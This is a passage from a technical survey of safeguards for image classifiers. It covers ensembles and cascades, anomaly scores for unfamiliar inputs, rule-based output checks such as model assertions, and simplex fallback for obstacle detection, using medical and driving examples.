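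Abe and colleagues then tested whether a larger network helps on the same inputs as an ensemble. They compared an ensemble of four small networks with one wider network that had the same overall Brier score, 0.084 on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. For each photograph, they calculated how much each improved on one small network. The two sets of improvements correlated at 0.81 on the ordinary photographs and 0.76 on the new ones, about as high as they would expect between two ensembles.

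They also found that ensembles are no more robust than single networks with the same accuracy on ordinary images. Across 137 CIFAR-10 models and 78 ImageNet models, accuracy on ordinary images predicted accuracy on shifted ones. Ensembles followed the same trend as single networks, even when they mixed architectures.

In a similar earlier experiment, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in their networks, but the wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium to heavy distortion. The two results differ but are compatible, because Abe and colleagues chose a large network that already matched the ensemble on ordinary data, while Ovadia and colleagues simply widened theirs. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that finding a matching network can take work, and they still regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve an existing model.

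For someone building safeguards, a bigger gap in their argument is that their shifted images all belonged to known classes. In *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation* (2023), Xia and Bouganis tested unknown classes too. They trained two families of image networks at five sizes each and formed two-member ensembles at each size. Larger single networks didn't reliably detect unknown classes better, and sometimes did worse. Adding a second member of the same size reliably reduced the share of unknown inputs that got through. A larger network is a reasonable substitute for an ensemble when the main concern is difficult versions of known classes, but it is less dependable when unknown classes are likely.

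### Reducing the cost

An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation and storage as one. Xia and Bouganis reduce the computation with a cascade, in which the second network runs only when its answer is likely to change the decision to pass or reject.

The first network processes every input. The system accepts the prediction if the network's confidence is far above the cutoff and rejects it if the confidence is far below. The second network runs only when the confidence falls within a window around the cutoff, and the system then uses the average of the two networks' outputs to decide. Xia and Bouganis set the window to cover the 10% of inputs just above the cutoff and the 10% just below it, so the second network runs on about a fifth of ordinary inputs.

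The table gives their results on ImageNet with a common network, ResNet-50. The coverage figures are for a risk of 5%.

| System | Coverage | Multiply-add operations per image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 54.2% | 4.09 billion | 39.7 ms |
| Two networks, both always run | 57.5% | 8.18 billion | 84.2 ms |
| Two networks in a cascade | 57.0% | 4.91 billion | 50.6 ms |

The cascade obtained most of the ensemble's extra coverage with 20% more computation than one network. With another type of network, a cascade of two medium-sized models matched the coverage of a single large one with less than 30% of its computation. Where computation is the main concern, these results greatly weaken the objection that a larger network would be simpler.

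Cascades have two drawbacks as safeguards. They can slow down when the data shift, because more inputs may then fall inside the window. Xia and Bouganis restored the speed by adjusting the window to the confidence scores of incoming images, which requires no labels. Cascades also skip the second network whenever the first is very confident, even if the first is wrong and the second might have disagreed. In the ResNet-50 test, the cascade lost only half a percentage point of coverage compared with the full ensemble, but a hospital worried about rare, confident errors might still prefer to run both networks on every scan.

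Another way to cut the cost is for members to share most of their weights. In a batch ensemble, all members use the same weight matrix W in each layer, and each multiplies it, element by element, by a small pattern of its own:

Wᵢ = W ⊙ (rᵢ sᵢᵀ)

The vector rᵢ has one number for each input to the layer, and sᵢ has one for each output. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, eight separate networks need 8 million weights, while a batch ensemble of eight needs 1 million shared weights plus 16,000 numbers for the vectors.

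Thuy and Benoit tested this on computer-generated images of industrial parts, where a classifier had to recognise five kinds of truck cabin part. The table gives compute relative to a single network.

| System | Accuracy | Training time | Running time | Stored weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 97.72% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deep ensemble of eight | 98.53% | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Batch ensemble of eight | 98.65% | 1.85 | about 1.5 | about 1.1 |

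They also tested two other low-compute methods. One saves copies of a single network at several points in its training, and the other trains several small subnetworks inside one network. Both were less accurate than the ordinary single network.

The more demanding test mixed 1,500 images of the known parts with 3,000 images of ten unfamiliar ones. Without rejection, only about a third of the predictions could be right. With strict cutoffs on total uncertainty, accuracy among the accepted predictions reached 45% for the single network, 65% for the deep ensemble, and higher still for the batch ensemble. About one in three predictions accepted from the deep ensemble was still wrong, so an ensemble alone is a weak defence where new parts are common, though few factories would receive two unfamiliar parts for every known one. The network had about 81,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards,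 and the savings could differ for larger networks.

### Where disagreement did best

Some of the strongest results for disagreement come from medical image segmentation, where a network outlines an organ or tumour instead of choosing one class for the whole image. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) tested ways to find bad outlines in scans of brain tumours, hearts, prostates, lungs and kidneys. Most of the test sets included realistic changes, such as scanners from other manufacturers or patients from other hospitals.

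The best method compares the outlines from five separately trained networks. For each pair of outlines, it computes the Dice score, which is twice their shared area divided by the sum of their areas (or volumes, for 3D scans). Two outlines of 100 pixels each that share 80 pixels have a Dice score of 160/200, or 0.8. Five networks form ten pairs, and the method averages the ten Dice scores to get the confidence score for the image.

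This average consistently beat the alternatives, which included Monte Carlo dropout, the Mahalanobis distance and a network trained to predict the quality of an outline. It also beat averaging the ensemble's entropy over all pixels, which uses the same five networks. Pixels along an edge are nearly always uncertain, so a large organ with a long edge can have a high average entropy even when its outline is good. The Dice score hardly changes when two networks differ by a pixel along the edge of a large organ, but it drops when one of them misses half of a tumour.

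By contrast, Bernhardt and colleagues found that ensembling the medical classifiers in the previous section didn't reliably make the remaining errors easier to find. Disagreement may work better for segmentation because each network produces thousands of labels per image, so an error in part of the image can show up as disagreement there. A classifier gives only one answer per image, and five networks can easily agree on a wrong one.

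### Ensembles of large pretrained models

Many current classifiers start from a foundation model, a large network that someone else has already trained on a very large dataset. Few hospitals could train five such models from scratch, so researchers have recently looked for ways to make the models in an ensemble differ without training each one from scratch.

Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, start by breaking each weight matrix into a sum of simple terms:

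W = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

In each term, vᵢ picks out one pattern in the layer's input, uᵢ gives the corresponding pattern in its output, and σᵢ sets the strength of the connection. All members share the patterns, but each has its own values of σᵢ. Turkoglu and colleagues report results comparable to those of an ensemble of separate models, with less than 1% more parameters than a single model. This saves storage, but each member must still compute its own prediction.

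An even simpler approach keeps the whole pretrained network and gives each member only its own final layers. Researchers have tried this on models that predict a number, the energy of a group of atoms, instead of a class. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training* (2026) describes ensembles of 16 to 64 such members. *Multi-head committees enable direct uncertainty prediction for atomistic foundation models* (2025) reports that disagreement between members correlated well with the actual error, with only a slight loss of accuracy.

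Ensemble members that share a network also share its weaknesses. If the network's features for an aneurysm and a healthy vessel are almost identical, every final layer receives the same misleading input. Ovadia and colleagues' results give some reason for concern, although they used different methods and much smaller networks. They tested two techniques that add randomness only at the last layer. On distorted CIFAR-10 images, neither clearly improved on a single network (median Brier scores of 0.416 and 0.431, against 0.425). On text, both gave more confident wrong answers than the single network.

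Combining foundation models from different developers avoids relying on one set of features. *When Foundation Models Disagree* (2026) applies this idea to digitised microscope slides of tissue. Pathology models differ in their pretraining data, architecture and training objective, and they tend to fail in different ways. Across seven tasks, tracking the disagreement between models gave better calibration and error ranking than averaging their probabilities. It also did better than the best single model for each task, chosen with hindsight.

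This result does not necessarily contradict Abe and colleagues' finding that mixed architectures added no robustness. They measured performance on shifted images, and the models in each mixed ensemble had learned from the same training images. The pathology models learned from different collections, which is a more plausible source of different mistakes. They also differ in architecture and training objective, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most.

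## Scoring how unusual an input is

An anomaly score may flag an input even when every member of an ensemble predicts the same wrong class. But a score that detects unusual inputs well may still be a poor safeguard, because a classifier can be right on unusual inputs and wrong on ordinary ones.

### Four kinds of anomaly score

*Energy* is ln Σ exp(zₖ) over the classifier's logits, and a low value suggests an unfamiliar input. (Many papers put a minus sign in front, so that unfamiliar inputs have high energy.) The gallstone scan from the first section, with logits of 4, 2 and 1, scores 4.17. If the knee scan gets logits of 1, −1 and −2, its probabilities are also 84%, 11% and 4%, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Its energy is only 1.17, because energy also depends on the overall size of the logits.

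The *Mahalanobis distance* uses the network's internal features, usually those just before the logits. For each class k, engineers compute the average feature vector μₖ of its training examples. They also compute a covariance matrix S, which describes how the features vary together within a class. The score for an input with features f is the squared distance to the nearest class centre:

D² = minₖ (f − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f − μₖ)

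The matrix S⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and the gallstone centre is at (10, 4), far from the other centres. A scan at (13, 4) is 3 units, or 1.5 standard deviations, from the centre, so D² is 2.25. A scan at (10, 5.5) is 1.5 units, or 3 standard deviations, away, so D² is 9. The second scan is more unusual even though its Euclidean distance from the centre is smaller.

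*MahaVar* (2026) describes two refinements. The relative Mahalanobis distance compares the distance to the class with the distance to the training data as a whole, which helps detect unknown classes that resemble known ones. Mahalanobis++ first scales all feature vectors to the same length so that they better fit the bell-shaped distributions the formula assumes.

*Nearest-neighbour distance* does not assume that each class forms a single cluster. The system stores the features of the training examples and measures the distance from a new input to, say, the tenth closest. This helps when a class has several distinct forms. If gallstone scans form one cluster for single large stones and another for many small ones, the class centre may fall in the empty space between them. A strange scan that lands there has a small Mahalanobis distance but no close neighbours.

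*Reconstruction error* comes from an autoencoder, a separate network that compresses an input to a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. Engineers train it only on familiar inputs, so it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. However, the autoencoder may rebuild a simple unfamiliar image quite well, and a small abnormality affects too few pixels to change the average much.

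| Score | Computed from | What the system must add |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Logits | Nothing |
| Mahalanobis distance | Internal features | Class centres and a covariance matrix |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Internal features | Stored features of training examples |
| Reconstruction error | The input itself | A second network |

The first three scores depend on the main classifier's features, so they miss differences that those features don't capture. If an aneurysm barely changes the features, neither the distances nor the energy will reveal it, just as the Mahalanobis distance failed on the dogs in Li and colleagues' experiment. An autoencoder avoids this problem but has no information about which differences matter for the diagnosis. Another option is to compute the distances from a different network's features.

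### Near and far novelty

Researchers call an unknown class *near* if it resembles the known ones and *far* if it does not. For a classifier of abdominal scans, an aneurysm would be near and a photograph of a shoe would be far.

The best-known comparison of anomaly scores, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), uses this division between near and far novelty. It tested about 40 methods on four sets of known classes: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. For the CIFAR classifiers, near novelty means other photographs of objects, and far novelty means digits, textures and scenery. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied to divide novelty this way, so for ImageNet Zhang and colleagues called a collection near if its images were hard to detect as unknown. They tuned the methods on unknown classes that did not appear in the final test, a precaution missing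 from many earlier papers.

The table gives the AUROC for separating unknown classes from known ones. ASH removes or rescales some of the network's internal activations before computing energy.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
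| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% | 92.2% | 77.0% | 86.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

No method was best in every test. ASH was the best of these on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it improved on using the highest probability as the score by more than ten points for far novelty, but by only two for near novelty. Near novelty is usually the more worrying kind for a specialised classifier.

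The ranking also changes with the type of network. ASH did much worse on transformers than on the convolutional network in the table, while relative Mahalanobis did better. The training method can matter as much as the choice of score. With AugMix, which trains on blends of distorted copies of each image, ASH reached 82.2% on near novelty, the highest figure Zhang and colleagues obtained on ImageNet.

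Nearest-neighbour methods have drawbacks that accuracy figures don't measure. They need memory to store features, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the stored features could expose the training data to privacy attacks, which would be serious for patients' scans. They also report that nearest neighbours and ASH can be orders of magnitude slower than the simplest scores. Another study, described below, found that ASH took only 3% to 5% more time than ordinary classification, so its speed evidently depends heavily on the implementation.

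*Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) still uses OpenOOD's definitions, alongside those of OpenMIBOOD, a newer benchmark of medical images, and adds "extreme" novelty from entirely different fields. It retunes the methods for each benchmark because most researchers developed theirs on everyday photographs. A hospital should expect to retune them for its own data too.

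### Beyond new classes

An input can be unusual without belonging to a new class. Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, tested 17 scores on five types of shift from ImageNet:

- new classes
- images that an attacker has altered slightly to mislead the classifier
- synthetic images from generative models
- images corrupted by blur, noise, snow or brightness
- photographs that contain objects from two or more known classes

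The last type corresponds to a scan that shows both gallstones and a liver mass, for which no single answer is right.

The table gives the AUROC for a vision transformer. One version of the Mahalanobis distance uses only the last layer, and the other averages the distances from all layers.

| Score | New classes | Attacks | Synthetic | Corrupted | Several objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
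| Highest probability | 91% | 58% | 65% | 79% | 72% | 73% |
| Energy | 96% | 60% | 66% | 84% | 71% | 75% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 97% | 75% | 69% | 83% | 63% | 78% |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 89% | 86% | 72% | 96% | 26% | 74% |
| Combined detector | 95% | 83% | 78% | 93% | 73% | 84% |

The energy score detected new classes very well but did little better than guessing on attacked images. The all-layer Mahalanobis distance was the best single score for detecting attacks and corruptions, but its AUROC of 26% on photographs of several objects means it usually rated them as more typical than ordinary photographs. Guille-Escuret and colleagues concluded that existing scores work reliably only on the kinds of unusual input their designers built them for. The attacks in this test targeted only the classifier, so the results provide little evidence of how the scores would perform against an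 attacker who also tries to evade the detector.

The combined detector fits a statistical model to eight scores at once and flags unusual combinations. It was rarely the best on any one type of shift, but its average for the transformer was 6.9 points above the best single score. The paper reports a gain of 4.0 points for ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, but its results table implies only 1.9, because SHE, one of the existing scores, did better than the score used for the comparison. The full detector takes 10 to 14 times as long as ordinary classification. A faster version adds only about a quarter to classification time and averages 83% for the transformer.

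For a safeguard, the more important comparison may be on ordinary ImageNet photographs that the classifier gets wrong. For the transformer, the highest probability detected these errors with an AUROC of 89%, compared with 83% for the combined detector and 55% for the all-layer Mahalanobis distance. Broader coverage of unusual inputs came with weaker detection of ordinary errors, which is another reason to keep the confidence score when adding an anomaly score.

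### Unknown classes that resemble known ones

Novel inputs that resemble the known classes are still hard to detect in 2026. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) builds a demanding test from labelling mistakes in ImageNet, whose validation set contains some photographs that belong to none of its thousand classes. For example, a photograph of a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, is labelled "electric ray". Annotators checked 2,597 doubtful images and kept 655 that they could confidently assign to a class outside the list.

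The researchers then combined eight image classifiers with 21 anomaly scores. At the cutoff that passed 95% of the known images, even the best combination accepted 64.4% of the unknown ones. It used DINOv3, a network with 6.7 billion parameters, and a relative Mahalanobis distance with scaled features. ResNet-50, which has about 26 million parameters, accepted 80.2% with its best score. Variants of the Mahalanobis distance with scaled features were best for six of the eight networks, so the plain version's poor result in OpenOOD shouldn't rule out all Mahalanobis scores.

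Older tests look far easier than the new set. Using the best of the 21 scores for each test, a single strong classifier accepted 1.2% of unknowns on plants from iNaturalist and 16.9% on NINCO, one of OpenOOD's near collections, but 65.0% on the new set. That 65.0% is closer to a worst case than to a typical rate, since every image in the set already had a wrong ImageNet label. But a specialised classifier may well receive such hard cases, because an unknown condition that a radiographer sends to a gallstone classifier is likely to look something like a gallstone.

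Some older tests are difficult partly because they contain mistakes. *ICONIC-444* (2026) cites a "hayfield" category that overlaps with the known class "hay", and pictures of the sky that contain aeroplanes, also a known class. A detector is right to accept these images, but the benchmark counts it as wrong. Human experts also find it hard to decide whether an image shows a known class. Rozumnyi and colleagues' annotators found a valid ImageNet object in 197 of 474 images that an earlier team had marked as showing no ImageNet class.

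### Misleading backgrounds and harmless changes

A classifier can learn to rely on features that often appear with a class but aren't part of it. If most of the hospital's liver-mass scans came from one machine that prints a small logo in the corner, the network may treat the logo as evidence of a liver mass. A scan of an unknown condition from that machine could then fall close to the liver-mass centre and be scored as familiar, while an ordinary liver mass scanned on another machine could be scored as unusual.

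Zhang and colleagues suggest a possible reason why AugMix and similar training methods help, though they didn't test it directly. Varied copies of the same image make incidental details less useful to the classifier, so it may rely more on the object.

Backgrounds and image style can also make a detector look better than it is. If all the unknown images in a test come from a different collection, the detector may separate them by style without being able to recognise a new class. Rozumnyi and colleagues took their unknowns from ImageNet partly to avoid this. A change of collection doesn't always have this effect, though. Guille-Escuret and colleagues took their photographs of several objects from COCO. When they gave their detectors COCO photographs of single known objects, most scores were close to chance, so the change of collection alone had made little difference.

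A detector can also flag a change that does little harm. The vision transformer in the study classified 76% of strongly brightened photographs correctly, compared with 85% of ordinary ones. Yet the all-layer Mahalanobis distance separated the two groups with an AUROC of 86%. Rejecting most of the brightened photographs would mainly discard correct predictions. The energy score separated the groups much less well, with an AUROC of 66%.

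Guille-Escuret and colleagues argue that we may not need to choose between detecting shifted inputs and detecting the errors they cause, because the same scores tended to do well at both. But they tested error detection by comparing misclassified altered images with correctly classified ordinary ones. They left out the altered images that the classifier got right, so they couldn't measure the false alarms that the brightness example suggests.

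OpenOOD includes a test in which the detector should accept known classes even after corruption or a change of style. When the novel classes resembled ImageNet's, most methods' AUROC fell by more than 10%, and the AUROC of the classifier's highest probability fell from 76% to 61%. The classifier labelled only 54% of the known-class images correctly, so the test penalises detectors for rejecting the other 46%, which a safeguard would be right to reject.

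### Detectors built on pretrained models

If the main classifier's features don't capture what makes an input new, a large pretrained network may supply better ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this early on with DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels on a very large image collection. They kept the network fixed and trained only a final layer on ImageNet. The resulting classifier detected both near and far novelty consistently better than a network of the same type trained in the ordinary way. But DINOv2's successor, DINOv3, scored only 64.4% on the hardest test, so better features alone don't solve the problem.

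Vision-language models allow another approach. A model such as CLIP learns from images and their captions, and it places an image and a matching phrase close together in a shared space. It can therefore compare an image with the names of the known classes and with names *outside* the list. A method called NegLabel measures how much of the similarity goes to the known names:

s = Σ_known exp(cos/0.01) / [Σ_known exp(cos/0.01) + Σ_other exp(cos/0.01)]

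Here cos is the cosine similarity between the image's vector and each name's vector, which measures how closely they align. Suppose the photograph of the fish has a similarity of 0.30 to "electric ray" and 0.32 to "Denison barb", and the other names are too dissimilar to affect s. Then s is about 12%, so the system flags the image. Without "Denison barb" on the list, s would be close to 100%.

The result depends heavily on which outside names are available. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried several lists of names with eight vision-language models. The table shows the share of unknown images accepted when 95% of known images are accepted.

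| Names used for comparison | Average of eight models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Known classes only | 77.8% | 71.8% |
| 5,000 dictionary words unlike the known classes | 74.6% | 68.9% |
| 500 categories suggested by a language model | 70.2% | 64.6% |
| 20 close relatives of each known class, from a language model | 58.6% | 51.3% |
| The true names of the unknown images | 13.8% | 6.0% |

The last row shows that these models can often distinguish the unknown images when given the right names, but it is not a usable detector because nobody has those names in advance. A hospital that can list the conditions most easily mistaken for its three classes might therefore get a useful detector without collecting any examples of them, provided that the model had learned enough about ultrasound. Even with the best practical list, the detector missed about half of the unknown images.

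Vision-language models differ widely in how many concepts they recognise. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, tested 37 of them on 560 concepts, including culturally specific objects, fine textures and images containing text that conflicts with what they show. They counted a concept as recognised if its similarity to the image exceeded a cutoff calibrated for each model on unrelated images. Recognition rates ranged from 1.3% to 79.8% on the full set, and from 0.5% to 59.6% on a harder subset. Newer models were not reliably better. On the harder subset, the average rate was 48.4% for models released in 2022, 41.1% for 2023 and 52.4% for 2025. These rates depend on a strict cutoff and are not ordinary classification accuracy, but the variation is a good reason to test a model on the relevant concepts before relying on it.

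*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) tested recent CLIP-based detectors on three new benchmarks. The detectors struggled to varying degrees and, as with the older scores, none consistently beat the others.

### When the model has already seen the "unknown" classes

Pretraining also makes the benchmarks harder to interpret. A class can be absent from the main classifier's list but common in the data used to pretrain the underlying network. *ICONIC-444* warns that such exposure may artificially inflate detection results. *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (2023) had already argued that performance depends on how close the unknown inputs are to the pretraining data, and that previous studies had used test images quite unlike that data.

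The standard benchmark OpenOOD includes SSB-hard, a collection of 980 classes from ImageNet-21k, which is a larger relative of ImageNet. Five of the eight classifiers that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested had trained on ImageNet-21k labels before their final training on the usual thousand classes, so they may have already learned many of the "unknown" classes. This doesn't necessarily make those classes easy to detect, since the strong classifier that accepted 16.9% of NINCO's images accepted 33.1% of those in SSB-hard. The size of the earlier training's effect is unclear without a matching network that never trained on those classes.

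Web-scale models are harder to check because their training data are often not public. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) tested twelve pairings of a model and a medical question-answering benchmark for signs that the model had seen the benchmark in training, and found statistically significant signals in two of them on its main test. It found overlap in image sources for one benchmark, but traced another apparent signal to the way the benchmark groups its questions by microscope slide.

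Exposure during pretraining is an advantage if it covers the unknown inputs in deployment as well as it covers those in the benchmark. A benchmark whose unknowns are common animals is therefore misleading for a hospital whose unknowns are rare conditions that hardly ever appear online. Before choosing a detector, the hospital should test it on unpublished scans from its own archive, including conditions outside the classifier's list and harmless variations such as scans from a different machine.

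## Checking outputs against rules and other evidence

Some confident errors on ordinary-looking inputs get past both ensembles and anomaly scores. An output check can catch some of them by using outside information, such as a patient's record, traffic regulations or the signal from a second sensor.

### Four kinds of rule

The table gives an example of each main kind of rule. Lidar is a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses.

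| Kind of rule | Example | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted values | A patient without a gallbladder cannot have gallstones in it | The classifier mistakes bowel gas for a gallstone |
| Logical relations | A stop sign must be red and octagonal | The classifier labels a round blue sign "stop" |
| Consistency over time | A heart-rhythm label must not change and change back within 30 seconds | A burst of noise produces a false diagnosis |
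| Agreement with another sensor | Every vehicle in the lidar data must overlap one in the camera image | The camera network misses a parked car |

The time rule comes from European cardiology guidelines, which require at least 30 seconds of signal before a doctor diagnoses atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat. When camera and lidar readings conflict, at least one is wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which. A safeguard can still reject the prediction.

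### Model assertions

In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) wrote such rules as short programs. A *model assertion* is a function that takes the inputs and outputs of one or more models and returns a severity score, where zero means nothing was flagged. Their sensor check, for example, returns the number of boxes from the lidar network that overlap no box from the camera network.

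For consistency rules, a developer only has to supply a way to identify an object, a list of attributes that should stay the same, and a minimum time between changes. The software then generates the checks. In television news, the object might be a presenter's face and the attributes gender and hair colour.

Kang and colleagues tested six assertions on four systems, which analysed faces in television news, vehicles in traffic video, vehicles around a self-driving car, and heart rhythms. No assertion took more than 60 lines of code. For each one, they picked 50 flagged cases at random and checked by hand whether the model had made an error.

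| The assertion objects when | Real errors among flagged cases |
|---|---|
| A face's attributes change within a scene | 100% |
| A heart-rhythm label changes and changes back within 30 seconds | 100% |
| A vehicle vanishes from the video and reappears | 96% |
| A vehicle appears only briefly | 88% |
| Three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 100% |
| Camera and lidar boxes disagree | 98% |

In the traffic video, some of these errors were among the most confident 6% of the network's detections, so checking for low confidence would not have caught them.

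These percentages would probably be lower for a better model. The news clips came from segments with known problems, and the traffic network was trained on still photographs before Kang and colleagues applied it to video of a street at night. Suppose a rule catches 20% of wrong predictions and falsely flags 0.1% of correct ones. About 96% of the cases it flags are real errors if the classifier is wrong 10% of the time, but only about 17% are if the classifier is wrong 0.1% of the time.

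### What the rules miss

A rule can miss most errors even when a high share of the cases it flags are real errors. Kang and colleagues also checked a commercial service's labels for 1,000 video frames, using the rule that a vehicle must have the same label in every frame. Of the 469 labels, 32 were wrong, and the rule caught four of them, a miss rate of 87.5%. The frames were selected at random, so many vehicles may have appeared in only one, leaving the rule no other label to compare. But even if every frame were labelled, the rule would miss a van that was consistently labelled as a truck.

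*Model Assertions* concerns errors that developers can describe in advance. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) looks at errors that such rules miss. Its system, Fixy, learns the usual size and speed of each class of object from existing labels, then ranks a model's outputs by how unlikely they are. The researchers removed the errors that three hand-written assertions had found in five driving scenes and ran Fixy on the remaining outputs. Of the ten outputs it ranked most suspicious in each scene, 82% were real errors, compared with 42% when the researchers selected outputs by the model's uncertainty. In one of the errors, the boxes overlapped from frame to frame and so did not flicker, but they changed in an implausible way. The model's confidence in some of these errors was as high as 95%.

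Learning the rules from data doesn't guarantee a better check, though. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, trained a monitor to produce readable rules about the conditions, such as weather and image contrast, in which a vehicle detector fails. The detector missed objects in about 41% of the test images, and the monitor flagged only about 4% of those images. About 55% of its alarms were justified, so it did somewhat better than flagging the same number of images at random, but it caught none of the errors the researchers counted as hazardous. They claim in their abstract that the monitor increases safety more than other monitors while keeping the system available, but their results support the availability claim much better than the safety claim.

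### Retraining on flagged cases

Flagged cases can also help improve the model. One method uses the rule to generate new training labels. If a car's box disappears for one frame, the software can fill it in from the car's position in the frames before and after. Kang and colleagues retrained three models on such labels, with no new human labelling. The first two results in the table use mean average precision, a score out of 100 for how well a detector's boxes and classes match the true ones.

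| System | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic video | Mean average precision | 34.4 | 49.9 |
| Self-driving car | Mean average precision | 10.6 | 14.1 |
| Heart rhythms | Accuracy | 70.7% | 72.1% |

The large gain on traffic video came from only 1,000 extra frames, 750 of which had triggered the flicker rule. The car's new camera labels came from the lidar network's boxes, so any mistakes in those boxes could have entered the training data.

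The other method uses the assertions to choose which cases people should label. Kang and colleagues' algorithm favours cases flagged by the assertions whose alarms fell most after the previous round of training. On the traffic video, it reached a mean average precision of 62 with 40% fewer labels than choosing frames at random or by the model's uncertainty, though the team ran this comparison only twice. On heart rhythms, where there was only one assertion, choosing flagged cases did about as well as choosing uncertain ones.

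Retraining may make a rule less useful as a safeguard. A model that has learned to keep its boxes steady will trigger the flicker rule less often, even when a steady box has the wrong label. Fewer alarms after retraining are therefore weak evidence that the errors have gone, so the team should measure accuracy separately.

### Using logic to recognise unfamiliar inputs

Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning*, combined neural networks with a set of logical rules. For German traffic signs, one network predicts the type of sign, another its colour and a third its shape. The rule for stop signs is:

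stop sign → red ∧ octagon

The arrow means "implies" and ∧ means "and". There are 1,720 possible combinations of type, colour and shape, and the rules permit only 43, one for each type of sign. The system rejects an image whose predicted combination breaks a rule. If the combination is valid, the system uses the average of the three networks' confidence scores to decide whether to reject the image.

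In one example, the classifier labelled an unrelated image "priority road" with 100% confidence. Priority-road signs are yellow squares, but the other networks detected a red square, so the system rejected the image. The rules also caught an ordinary error, in which the classifier had labelled a partly hidden sign "keep right" with 96% confidence.

Kirchheim and colleagues tested the method on traffic signs, 16 classes of primates and 33 types of fruit. The primate rules came from an existing hierarchy of concepts (every gibbon is an ape, and no ape is a monkey), and the fruit rules matched each fruit to its colour. The table gives the AUROC for separating familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

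| Method | Traffic signs | Primates | Fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 99.0% | 95.0% | 96.4% |
| Several networks, no rules | 99.8% | 95.9% | 98.2% |
| Several networks with rules | 99.9% | 92.2% | 98.5% |
| ViM | 97.0% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

On traffic signs, most of the improvement over the highest probability came from using several networks. Before rounding, the networks added 0.73 percentage points and the rules another 0.08. The gain from the rules was statistically significant over ten training runs but small, partly because the unfamiliar images were textures and scenes that looked nothing like traffic signs, so they were easy to detect without rules.

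On primates, the rules made detection worse because the networks often contradicted one another on familiar images. The primate system makes eight predictions per image. If each were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all eight would be right for only 66% of images, so adding rules and networks tends to cause more false alarms. However, the class network had mislabelled 47% of the familiar primates that the rules rejected, compared with 19% of all familiar primates. Rejecting those mislabelled images would be useful in a safeguard, but the other 53% were labelled correctly and would be false alarms.

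The traffic-sign results also suggest that the networks shared errors. If their answers to unrelated images had been spread evenly over all combinations, only one image in 40 would have satisfied the rules. The rules alone had an AUROC of 86%, which for a yes-or-no check implies that roughly a quarter of the unrelated images passed. Kirchheim and colleagues had trained a separate network for each property to avoid shared errors, but all three learned from the same photographs. An image with a large blue patch might therefore lead all three to give answers that fit the same blue sign.

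A fourth network, trained on unrelated images, decided whether a picture showed a traffic sign at all. Adding it raised the AUROC on traffic signs to 99.94%. In one failure, the classifier labelled an unrelated image "keep left" with 96% confidence. The other networks detected a blue circle and a real traffic sign, so every rule held and the image passed.

### Letting a simpler component take over

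In a moving car, there may be no time to pass a rejected prediction to a person. The *simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha introduced for control systems, pairs a complex component that performs well with a simpler one that engineers can verify. The complex component normally runs the system, but the simpler component takes over when the system approaches an unsafe state.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to obstacle detection. A learned system drives the car, while a geometric algorithm searches the lidar data for obstacles and brings the vehicle to a stop if the learned system has missed one in the car's path. The algorithm does not classify the obstacle, because a car can avoid an object without identifying it. The paper describes a fatal crash in which the car's software kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her.

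The algorithm is simple enough for engineers to work out when it must succeed. It always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.1 metres. An obstacle half a metre tall is then certain to be detectable up to 40 metres away. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared can stop within 40 metres from 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. Below that speed, with a further allowance for reaction time, the car can always stop before it hits an obstacle of that height.

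The resulting guarantee is strong but narrow: if obstacle detection is the only part of the learned system that fails, the car will not collide. It also requires that

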